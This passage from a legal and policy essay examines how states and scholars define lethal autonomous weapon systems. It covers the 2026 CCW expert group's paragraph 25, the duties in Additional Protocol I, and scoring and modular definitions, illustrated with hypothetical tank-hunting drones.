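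**Parts of the system.** The draft referred to "functionally integrated" components. Russia wanted the definition to cover weapons whose sensors, command software and munitions are in separate places. Israel feared the phrase would also cover outside sources of information that aren't really part of a weapon, and proposed "integral" components. India was concerned about civilian technology, since most of the components have peaceful uses. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair changed the phrase to components "that operate together", which he thought meant the same thing in simpler language.

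Russia, the United States, India, Israel and South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force or death. Norway replied that "lethal" should describe what a weapon can do, because otherwise nobody could classify a weapon until after it had fired. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived. The chair said he needed the words "with lethal force" to get consensus, and that sub-paragraph (b) would keep a weapon within the characterisation even if a particular use of it killed nobody.

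China proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This was meant to exclude, for example, equipment for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone by accident. That is a fair example of what a test based on capability can wrongly cover, but China's wording would have excluded far more. A drone that hunts tanks is designed primarily to destroy vehicles, even though it will usually kill the crew, so Tuesday's drone would have been exempt.

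The chair answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, an anti-aircraft gun that soldiers discovered was extremely effective against tanks. India, which preferred "designed to" but didn't insist on it, acknowledged that similar words had caused trouble before. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and states have argued over whether this leaves out white phosphorus shells, which can burn people severely but are munitions that militaries often describe as smoke munitions.

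### When people have chosen the target

Sub-paragraph (a) was the hardest to negotiate. It kept a weapon within the characterisation even if a human had designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It exempted the weapon, however, if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined the "specific target or group of targets".

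Pakistan saw that the exemption could cancel the rule, because militaries usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counts as a group, an operator who enters "tanks" has determined a group of targets, and the weapon is exempt. On this reading, the text would not cover munitions that search a wide area for a category of object, which Pakistan described as the systems that had led to the talks.

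The chair proposed "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Brazil, Norway and others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each object in the group. Russia rejected their version. The chair thought it made the word "group" pointless, since one could just write "specific target or targets", the wording Pakistan and Mexico wanted.

The two phrases give different results for a convoy. Suppose scouts see 12 trucks leave a depot together, and a commander sends a drone to attack "that convoy". The commander has determined a specific group but may know nothing about an individual truck in it, which could be an ambulance. "Group of specific targets" would arguably require someone to have checked each truck.

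Brazil raised a separate problem about time. States had written the exemption for fire-and-forget missiles, which reach their target soon after a person chooses it, but a loitering munition might search for one chosen target for hours or days while the situation behind the person's decision changes completely. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment gets worse the longer a weapon operates. The chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement" to the things that people must determine, but Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a torpedo will hit a moving ship. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, partly to avoid covering mines and loitering munitions already in use.

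Three days later the chair presented a new draft of the whole report and asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25 yet, because his team was "still doing some thinking" about it, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Paragraph 25 and the chair's understandings

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it, covers weapons and technology "operating together" if they meet these conditions:

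- The combination is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It engages the target "in a way that results in loss of life".
- No "human being operating the system" intervenes.

Before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. This answers Panama's question, because on the chair's reading "results in loss of life" describes what the weapon can do rather than what happened. A drone that can kill people is covered even if it hits an empty truck.

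He also recorded that the characterisation doesn't depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to include these criteria but hadn't adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't take a weapon out of the category by advertising it as an anti-vehicle system.

He added that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls under the characterisation. This explanation gives Pakistan and the ICRC most of what they wanted, but in a spoken statement rather than in the text.

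It also brings the text close to the American directive's "specific target group" and gives it the same problem, which is that a formation may scatter before the weapon arrives. The chair's explanation doesn't cover how long people's choice of a formation remains valid.

Nobody objected to the chair's reading before he suspended the meeting. His statement is useful evidence of what the group meant, but it has less authority than the paragraph itself. A government that later wants a narrower reading could say it agreed only to the paragraph's wording.

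### A capability that requires no skill

In paragraph 25, "capable" means able to do certain tasks without a human. The paragraph sets no standard for how *well* the machine must do them, so the definition is less technical than the word suggests. The machine doesn't have to understand intent, as Britain once required, or learn, as China required. Chile noted that it doesn't have to use AI at all. A crude drone that dives at any matching radio signal can qualify, as can one that tells tanks from buses in fog.

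South Africa proposed a standard of this kind. It wanted the text to cover systems that can "positively identify" a target, which it hoped would add certainty and reliability. Norway agreed that weapons *should* be able to do this but said a definition was the wrong place to require it. South Africa's wording would have excluded weapons that can't reliably identify their targets, even though there is more reason to regulate them. The adopted text uses "identifying" without "positively".

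Norway's argument seems right, and it suggests that "identifying" can't mean identifying correctly. But if the word means only registering something as a target, a landmine might qualify, since it registers a weight above its threshold. Excluding mines requires a meaning between these two, and paragraph 25 doesn't supply one. The Bakhmut drones raise the same difficulty, because a machine that attacks whatever it detects hardly needs to identify anything.

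The exemption for chosen targets complicates the chair's remark that what matters is what a system is capable of doing. It depends on what *people* did before a particular attack, so one weapon can be inside the characterisation on one mission and outside it on the next. The table applies the adopted opening, together with the exemption as the chair explained it, to weapons from earlier examples:

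| Weapon and use | Can it do the three tasks alone? | Who determined the specific target? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's drone, awaiting approval | Yes, with one setting changed | The operator | Probably not |
| Tuesday's drone, with or without its radio | Yes | The drone | Yes |
| Fire-and-forget missile at a chosen aircraft | Arguably | The pilot | No |
| Brimstone sent to search an area | Yes | The missile | Yes |
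| Harpy | Yes | The Harpy | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | The gun | Yes |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Only if a weight threshold counts | Whoever drives over it | Disputed |

Under the text, Tuesday's drone is classified the same way whether its radio is on or off, because the operator's ability to abort doesn't stop the drone from being capable of acting alone. In this respect the text is broader than the old Dutch, French and Chinese definitions, which all excluded weapons that people could stop or supervise. It also seems to include the Phalanx, which several states had hoped to leave out. Those states may still be able to exclude it, since sub-paragraph (c) leaves the characterisation open to later changes, and the draft version expressly allowed for excluding certain types of weapon.

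Paragraph 25 is mostly a command-relationship definition. Its opening covers weapons that can do without a human, and its exemption excludes them if a human chose the target anyway. Neither part depends on environmental uncertainty.

### Consensus and agreement

In his EJIL: Talk! article, subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the formula a mixed success. He thinks it leaves open key questions that will probably come back in future negotiations.

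His main example is the phrase "operating together". He argues that under the earlier wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target may change from day to day, while software elsewhere checks the result and passes it to the closest weapon. The autonomous weapon system is then a different collection of machines each time, and it may not be possible to say in advance what it consists of. Many states are legally required to review new weapons before using them, and they might now have to review sensors and software that are not weapons.

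Sari adds that a literal reading may cover individual components just because they are capable of contributing to an attack. This goes a little too far, because in the sentence that states adopted, "capable" describes the combination, and a weather station can't identify, select and engage anything. But a related problem remains, because the paragraph doesn't specify where a combination ends. Someone could draw the boundary around the missile battery or around the battery, the station and a satellite, and both combinations would be capable of the attack.

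The negotiations support his view that states accepted the same words for different reasons. Russia wanted the text to cover systems spread over several places, and Israel wanted it to exclude external components. Australia understood that the draft wasn't meant to cover software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon. The phrase "operating together" neither clearly supports nor clearly rules out any of these positions, which may be why states accepted it.

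Straight after the chair's statement on 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation was only descriptive and the report created no new legal obligations. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty, whereas Sri Lanka supported the paragraph containing the characterisation as a baseline for negotiating one.

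Still, states that once defined autonomous weapons as machines of the distant future have accepted a text that covers weapons now in service. They have also accepted that choosing a category of target, such as tanks, isn't enough to make a weapon non-autonomous. They haven't yet accepted any particular consequence of a weapon meeting the definition, which makes a broad definition much easier to accept.

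### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group sent its report to the CCW's Review Conference, where member states decide on the treaty's future. It recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption. Austria said there that the outcome was well below its expectations and that more deliberation wouldn't settle the remaining disputes. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

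At the conference on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

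Paragraph 25 could change during those two years. Norway had advised other states to start with a broad characterisation because it is easier to narrow one later than to widen it. If the rules become binding, states with a Phalanx or a Harpy will have a much stronger reason to try to narrow it.

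## What the law of war needs from a definition

Governments have agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but not on any new binding rule for such weapons. For now, the binding rules are mostly the ones that apply to every weapon. Many of them are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The Protocol doesn't mention autonomy, so a lawyer can apply it to a drone without deciding whether the drone is autonomous. But she needs other facts about the machine and the people who use it.

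### Three duties in Additional Protocol I

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers need to know what the weapon does, how often it goes wrong and where the military plans to use it. For the drone that attacked any tank in a valley, they might want to know how often it mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a tank. They also need to know the operator's orders and training, though not her name at this stage, because a drone that is lawful over an empty desert may be unlawful over a town.

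Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers don't direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon that they can't direct at one or whose effects they can't limit as the Protocol requires. Someone who fires an accurate missile into a town at random breaks the rule, so investigators have to find out what the attacker was aiming at. In other cases they have to find out what the weapon can do, which depends partly on where it is used. A drone that attacks every vehicle it sees might have limited effects on a fenced military airfield, but not on a motorway.

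The same article bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage the attackers anticipate. Whether an attack breaks this rule depends on what they could reasonably expect, not on what happened. If a commander had good reason to think there were no civilians in the valley, the attack may have been lawful even if the drone kills a farmer. But a commander who never checked may have acted unlawfully even if the drone hits only tanks.

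Article 57 places most of its precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. Someone must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, but the article doesn't specify who, or to whom it must become apparent. When Tuesday's drone flies with its radio off, nothing its camera records can become apparent to anyone until the mission is over.

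Neither an artillery shell nor the drone can be recalled after launch, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while the drone may search for two hours. It therefore matters whether the law counts the whole mission or each strike as an attack. If the mission is one attack, the operator can take her precautions before launch. But if each strike is a separate attack, it is hard to say who decided to strike the third tank the drone destroys.

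| Duty | Facts about the machine | Facts about people |
|---|---|---|
| Review new weapons (Article 36) | What it does in the planned conditions, and how often it goes wrong | How the military plans to use it |
| Avoid indiscriminate attacks (Article 51) | Whether attackers can aim it and limit its effects | What they aimed at, and what harm they could expect |
| Take precautions (Article 57) | What it can check, and whether anyone can stop it | Who planned or decided, what they knew, and what else they could have done |

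Every row needs both kinds of fact, so neither definition of autonomy could supply all the facts a lawyer needs.

### McFarland's two questions

In *Factors Shaping the Legal Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Military Systems* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2016), the legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that lawyers should connect the law with the technology by asking which legally regulated decisions people delegate to a machine and how its operators relate to it.

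The law of war usually has nothing to do with how the drone flies around a storm, however clever its software is, but Articles 51 and 57 regulate how it picks one vehicle out of twelve. The same task can also be regulated on one occasion and not on another. Choosing a route is normally a technical matter, but it affects how many civilians are in danger if one route brings the drone to the tank on an open road and another brings it there as the tank passes a clinic.

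McFarland also claims that control and responsibility move towards the people who develop and deploy the system. A pilot who drops a bomb by hand decides at that moment where it should fall. With Tuesday's drone, engineers chose the training pictures and the confidence threshold, and a commander chose the valley. A stricter threshold can greatly reduce the number of vehicles the drone wrongly flags, so the engineer who sets it may have more influence over how many tractors the drone attacks than the operator who launches it.

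Legal duties don't automatically follow this shift in control, though. Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who set a threshold three years earlier, in another country, can hardly be said to have planned it. The weapon review under Article 36 covers her choice, but that article binds the state, not the engineer. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do. So a government can usually be held responsible, while the individual with the most influence over a mistake may have broken no rule. McFarland's claim seems right about where investigators should look, but they may not find an individual they can punish.

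### A known operator and an unpredictable weapon

Suppose the operator receives a new drone on Friday. She sends it to the same valley as on Tuesday, with the same order and the radio off, and signs a form accepting responsibility. This drone's software keeps learning in flight. In one set of 100 trials it attacked the wrong vehicle twice, and in the next set it did so 35 times. The engineers can't explain the difference or predict which set its performance in the valley will resemble.

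McFarland's questions get nearly the same answers on both days. The operator delegates the choice of vehicle, launches the drone, and can't intervene afterwards. Yet Tuesday's mission could be lawful if the drone has a good record in such valleys and the operator checked for civilians, while Friday's probably isn't if civilians are around.

The operator on Friday can't form a reasonable expectation of the harm. If every wrong vehicle were a bus carrying 20 civilians, all of whom died, each attack would kill an average of 0.4 civilians at the lower error rate and 7 at the higher one. The law of war doesn't use a formula like this, but someone who doesn't know whether to expect 0.4 deaths or 7 can't judge whether the harm would be excessive. Her signature makes it easier to hold her responsible for the attack, but the attack could still be unlawful.

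One could fairly read McFarland as counting what an operator knows about her weapon as part of her relationship to it. But that brings a technical fact into the relationship, since only testing can establish how the drone behaves in that valley. The case supports his point about developers much better, because the engineers caused the trouble when they decided to let the drone learn in flight, perhaps with the approval of whoever reviewed the weapon.

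An unpredictable machine can still have predictable effects. If Friday's drone could only reach a stretch of sea with nothing in it but enemy warships, people would know that it wouldn't hit a civilian object, even though they couldn't predict which ship it would hit. Article 51 requires attackers to limit a weapon's effects, and they can sometimes do this by choosing where to use it.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate

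The GGE's negotiators tried to write this requirement into their report. Their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, prohibits using LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". The July 2026 draft kept the rule as paragraph 32. The rule would prohibit using Friday's drone over a busy valley, but probably not over the warships.

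The wording changed in the last week. Russia wanted the paragraphs on banned weapons to end with "must not be used" instead of opening with "it is prohibited", and called the change purely stylistic. Norway agreed that the meaning was much the same but wanted an explicit prohibition, to reflect the two-tiered approach. A day later Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those "expressed as must", according to the United Nations transcript, so Russia's wording seems to have been adopted.

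On 3 September, the chair removed another paragraph of the draft, which covered manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring banned weapons. He explained that morning, according to the United Nations transcript, that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the adopted report doesn't mention design or development. The report still restricts systems that can't comply with international humanitarian law.

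A government could therefore build and store Friday's drone without going against this part of the report. This is a gap if McFarland is right that developers make many of the important decisions. Weapon reviews partly fill it, but states argued about those too. Türkiye objected that the draft took its wording from Article 36 of a protocol it hasn't joined. According to the United Nations transcript of an earlier session, Ukraine replied that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews while some members have none, so recommending reviews doesn't amount to imposing the treaty. Türkiye eventually accepted the provision on the understanding that each state would follow its own obligations.

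The United States and Russia also opposed a separate provision on reviewing changes to existing weapons. Britain suggested limiting it to changes with a "material impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets or on its expected effects. For software, this provision may matter more than the original review, because a weapon that passed might not pass again after an update.

### Human judgement and control

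Paragraph 36 of the draft was mostly about people. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what it contained:

- oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether the attack is lawful
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the target and the mission parameters
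- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Tuesday's mission could meet most of this list even with the radio off. A commander could approve it, limit it to one valley for two hours, and have engineers lock the settings. The deactivation requirement would be harder to meet, unless a shutoff timer or the option of shooting the drone down counts.

The provision on changing parameters has a similar problem in borderline cases. Türkiye told the group that it read this provision as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. If self-protection only means dodging a missile, few people will object. But if it means firing back, a drone could attack a vehicle that isn't on its list of targets, and the authorisation would have to specify exactly when it may do so.

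Under a later draft, states were to consider certain factors "as feasible" when exercising judgement and control. Sri Lanka feared that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Article 57 uses the same word to set how much attackers must do to verify a target, which is "everything feasible". States could use the draft's wording as an excuse for doing less.

States also disagree about whether the law already requires human control. In a 2025 exchange described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States said that human control isn't a deliberate requirement of IHL. Britain accepted this but argued that people need to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects to comply with the law. Britain's position fits the Protocol well because, although none of the three articles mentions human control, someone who can't judge or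 limit what a weapon will do can't fulfil them.

### Predictability and testing

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraphs 38 and 39 of the July draft also required testing in realistic and variable environments and "adequately predictable and reliable" functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Paragraph 39(c) required weapons to be traceable and explainable.

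A representative of Nottingham University gave the group separate definitions of reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability, which are recorded in the United Nations transcript. Reliability is the probability that a weapon functions correctly. Predictability means that people can anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Traceability means recording inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them, and explainability means understanding them. A drone that mistakes every snow-covered tractor for a target is predictable in winter but unreliable. If it has a flight recorder, it may also be traceable, even if no engineer can explain the error.

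The word "explainable" was removed from the draft on 3 September. The United States wanted to delete the whole subparagraph and tie the remaining measures more closely to compliance with IHL. Israel also supported the deletion, saying it was unclear what standard "traceable" set. Britain had pointed out that none of these technical terms has a distinct legal meaning. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability isn't realistic for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably".

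Pakistan answered that nobody was seeking absolute predictability, but people can't anticipate a weapon's effects unless they can predict its behaviour. Switzerland asked how anyone could otherwise estimate civilian harm. Both countries seem right that some predictability follows from duties states already accept. The objection that the words are vague is more a reason to define them, as Nottingham's representative did, than to delete them.

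The adopted report omits more than the draft of 3 September did. Human Rights Watch reports that it refers to none of the four qualities. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report's measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon may be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

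Friday's drone would presumably fail this requirement, since nobody understands what effects to expect from it. But a drone that consistently hits the wrong vehicle one time in three could pass, because its users would know its error rate. They might still break Article 51 by launching it near civilians. A reliability requirement would have given testers something to measure before launch.

The argument over testing was less heated. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and Britain wanted to require simulations only when necessary. Russia proposed a shorter text about testing in "the expected operational environments", which leaves out the draft's idea of variable conditions. Shaya's neural network, which did well only on familiar ground, would have passed a test limited to the places its developers expected.

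### Does the report divide the work between the two approaches?

The report uses roughly a relational test to determine which weapons it covers, since paragraph 25 defines them mostly by their relationship to human command. One could also read the report as relying on technical standards to determine how militaries may use those weapons.

The second half was only partly true even of the July draft. That draft set technical standards for predictability and reliability, but its most detailed rules covered commanders, limits and the power to change a mission. Some provisions belonged to both approaches. A two-hour limit, for example, is set by a human but works only if the machine keeps to it. The adopted report moves further towards human command and replaces the technical terms with a general requirement of understanding.

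This matters for South Africa's proposal that weapons be able to "positively identify" a target. Norway was right to want that requirement kept out of the definition, but it then needs to appear elsewhere, and the explicit terms closest to it were dropped. States that want the requirement will have to rely on the general duties in the law of war or add it during the next two years of talks.

### Stronger limits or existing law

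The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed two further limits. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

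The ICRC supports banning autonomous weapons that target people because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't create a significant risk of violations of the law of war. The victims could be civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Human rights law generally allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and that judgement is difficult to automate using sensors.

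The other limit concerns how long a target stays lawful. A bus that carries soldiers is a military objective because of its use, and becomes a civilian object again when it returns to exclusively civilian use. A tank usually remains a military objective wherever it goes. A drone that searches for hours is therefore more likely to hit something protected if it is sent to attack that bus than if it is sent to attack tanks.

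Both limits would exclude some real weapons, though the Phalanx could still shoot at missiles. The Bakhmut drones would violate the first limit. The Russian drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would violate the second, even if it had navigated perfectly, because a petrol station isn't military by nature.

The restriction to objectives by nature has drawbacks. It would stop an autonomous drone from attacking ordinary lorries full of ammunition on a road that civilians left months ago, although a pilot could lawfully attack them. It also wouldn't protect a tank crew that had surrendered by radio. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower for objectives by nature, which seems plausible.

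Russia doesn't think any of this is necessary. It told the September meeting that IHL already applies fully to these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Türkiye took a narrower position, joining the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

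Türkiye's last point is sound, and the draft's list of measures didn't require constant control either. Russia is also right that existing law applies, which the ICRC doesn't dispute. Russia and the ICRC disagree about whether general duties are enough. To show that an attack broke Article 51 or 57, investigators often have to establish what a commander knew and could have expected, perhaps from secret test results. Under the ICRC's limits, they would mainly have to establish what the weapon was set to attack. General duties also applied to mines and incendiary weapons before 1980, but states still wrote CCW protocols with specific rules for both.

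## Definitions that use both tests

Lawyers need facts about both the machine and the people who use it, so it seems natural for a definition to include both. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, a 2016 Holy See paper for the CCW characterised armed robots by the degree and duration of human supervision, the predictability of the robot's behaviour, and the environment in which it operates. A definition like this has to specify how much each criterion counts when they give different results, as they do for a crude drone that nobody supervises.

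### One function at a time

The functional approach avoids some of this trouble by describing each of a weapon's functions separately. Boulanin and Verbruggen chose this approach for their study because they consider calling a whole system autonomous imprecise, "if not meaningless". Some functions need more self-governance than others, and people may control some and leave the rest to the machine. This division can also change during a mission.

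The table describes the imaginary tank-hunting drone in this way, on the day it waited for approval and on the day it flew with its radio off:

| Function | What the machine can do | Human part on Monday | Human part on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Plan a route and fly around a storm | Choose the valley | Choose the valley |
| Find and identify | Tell a tank from a bus | Check the picture | None after launch |
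| Choose a target | Pick any tank it finds | Approve or refuse | Choose the type of target before launch |
| Attack | Hit the tank | Call it off if necessary | None after launch |

The machine's abilities are the same on both days, while the human part changes in every row except navigation. Readers can see both facts in the table without deciding which one "autonomy" refers to.

Listing functions doesn't show which ones matter, though. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon's work into mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate, but people do the targeting. In Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, motion detectors find targets and people handle everything else. Counting functions would make the munition more autonomous than the gun, even though the gun does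 the targeting, the one job that worries most people.

*Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Under this definition, neither of Firlej and Taeihagh's examples is autonomous, because people choose the munition's target and fire the gun.

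The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) uses "without human intervention" to mean that, after someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensor data match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore can't determine in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will strike (ICRC 2026). A weapon doesn't qualify if it only navigates by itself or only locks on to a target that someone has already defined, so the definition excludes the last-mile guidance on Ukrainian drones. Mines do qualify, because a weight above 150 kilograms is also a target profile, and the ICRC calls them "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

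The ICRC made the definition broad on purpose. In 2016 it argued that governments could look at weapons already in service to learn what makes some of them acceptable. It also thought the core legal and ethical questions were the same whether people called a weapon "highly automated" or "autonomous".

The ICRC's definition doesn't require the machine to perform its critical functions well. The ICRC considers ability later, when someone assesses whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Its list of relevant factors includes the task, the type of target, the environment, how far the weapon moves and for how long, whether it adapts, how reliable it is, and whether people can supervise it and switch it off. So the ICRC uses both tests, but only the weapon's relationship to human command determines whether it counts as autonomous.

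Which functions count as "critical" is still a matter of judgement, and other states have drawn the line elsewhere. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a Swiss working definition that covers weapons able to partly or fully replace a human in "tasks governed by IHL". Choosing a route could be such a task if one route leads past a clinic. The Swiss definition is therefore broader, and harder to apply, because it can cover a function on one flight but not on the next.

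### Scores on several scales

Engineers who want more detail than a yes or no for each function can score a machine on several scales at once. The best-known example is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing in 2003. It has three axes:

- **Mission complexity:** how many tasks the machine has to do, how they depend on each other, and how much it has to coordinate with others.
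- **Environmental difficulty:** how hard the surroundings are to operate in, because of terrain, weather, obstacles or an enemy.
- **Independence from humans:** how much of the mission the machine does without an operator's help.

The first two axes roughly follow the technical approach, and the third follows the command-relationship approach. The scores apply to a machine on a particular mission in particular surroundings. This is sensible because some target-recognition software performs badly in a new place.

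The Harpy, a loitering munition that dives at enemy radars, might score 3 for mission complexity on a scale from 0 to 10, because it works alone and has one job. It might score 4 for environmental difficulty, because it has to find radars in unknown places but flies through mostly empty air. It might score 9 for independence, because nobody takes part after launch, although people set the search area and the category of target. These scores are illustrative, and two careful assessors could easily disagree by a point or two.

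| | Mission complexity | Environmental difficulty | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Monday's drone | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Tuesday's drone, radio off | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7.3 |

The Harpy and Monday's drone have the same average, although the Harpy is a simple machine that nobody can stop and the drone is a capable machine that needs permission to act.

The tie also depends on giving each axis the same weight. Let w be the weight of independence, and divide the rest equally between the other two axes:

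Harpy = 9w + 3.5(1 − w)

Monday's drone = 3w + 6.5(1 − w)

The Harpy and Monday's drone score the same when w, the weight given to independence, is one third. The Harpy leads by 6.25 to 4.75 if w is one half, and the drone leads by 5.8 to 4.6 if w is one fifth. No experiment could show which weight is correct, so people who disagreed about what autonomy is would now disagree about w. It seems better to report the three scores separately.

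*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article by Jeffrey Bradshaw, who studies how people and machines work together, and three colleagues, proposes a simpler division. It separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Monday's drone is quite self-sufficient but has little freedom over its strikes. The drones reportedly tested near Bakhmut attacked whatever they encountered, so they had a great deal of freedom but very little ability to use it well.

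Comparing the two properties is more useful than adding them up. A machine with more freedom than it can handle will make mistakes that nobody corrects. If it has much less than it can handle, it will waste its operator's time. For example, if Monday's drone needed permission for every turn, its operator would have less attention left for the strike. But the comparison doesn't establish how much freedom a weapon *should* have. For moral or legal reasons, people may want to keep the decision to kill, even if the machine could identify tanks perfectly.

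### Lundgren and Wood's modular definition

Lundgren and Wood, who rejected Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as too demanding, doubt that any single definition can serve every purpose. In their example, a geneticist may need to define a yellow Labrador by its taxonomy and the genes for its coat, while for other purposes it is enough to call it a dog traditionally used to retrieve hunted birds. They think the definition of a weapon should likewise depend on why people need to define it.

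Their proposal starts with a base definition and adds terms to it. The base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes animals and soldiers. Without it, they argue, the usual definitions would cover combat dogs and the bats that American researchers hoped to fit with incendiary devices in the Second World War. They want the base definition to be neutral about whether such weapons exist yet, what they are for and whether they are acceptable.

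They then describe ten kinds of term that people can add, including the level of autonomy, the functions the machine performs alone, whether its designers meant it to be lethal, and whether it targets people or objects. Others concern movement, swarming, and electronic or cyber attacks.

Suppose a government wants special rules for weapons that move around looking for people to attack and that nobody can stop. It could build a definition like this:

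1. **Base definition.** This covers the Phalanx gun, the Harpy, Tuesday's drone, the Super aEgis II turret and the Bakhmut drones.
2. **Functions.** The weapon must find, select and attack its targets without help. The same weapons remain, but the government has made clear that navigation alone isn't enough.
3. **Target type.** The weapon must be programmed to attack people, alone or along with other targets. This removes the Phalanx, the Harpy and Tuesday's drone.
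4. **Movement.** The weapon must move around while it searches. This removes the turret as long as it stays in one place.
5. **Level of autonomy.** The weapon must be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the operator has no say in the action. The Bakhmut drones remain because they had no connection to anyone.

The result is a mobile weapon, programmed to attack people, that can find, select and attack them by itself while nobody can stop it. This description is much more precise than "autonomous weapon", and critics can point to the specific term they object to.

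The last step depends heavily on which scale the government chooses. Lundgren and Wood write only "autonomy of level n" and leave the scale to whoever uses the definition, so the original disagreement about what autonomy means remains unsettled. If the government had chosen a scale of technical ability and required a high score, the rule would have excluded the Bakhmut drones and covered nothing on the list.

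The term for functions also has a flaw, because in Lundgren and Wood's example the chosen functions replace "identify, select, and engage" instead of adding to them. If someone chose only navigation, a missile that merely steered itself would count as an autonomous weapon, although it doesn't meet the base definition. A drafter can avoid this by keeping the three original tasks and adding any others.

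The base definition also has the same problem with the word "can" as the Pentagon's, since it arguably covers Monday's drone even while the drone waits for approval. Adding a condition about what the weapon is permitted to do would fix this. Just Security's reading of the Pentagon's definition, "able and authorized", includes such a condition and may be the shortest definition that uses both tests.

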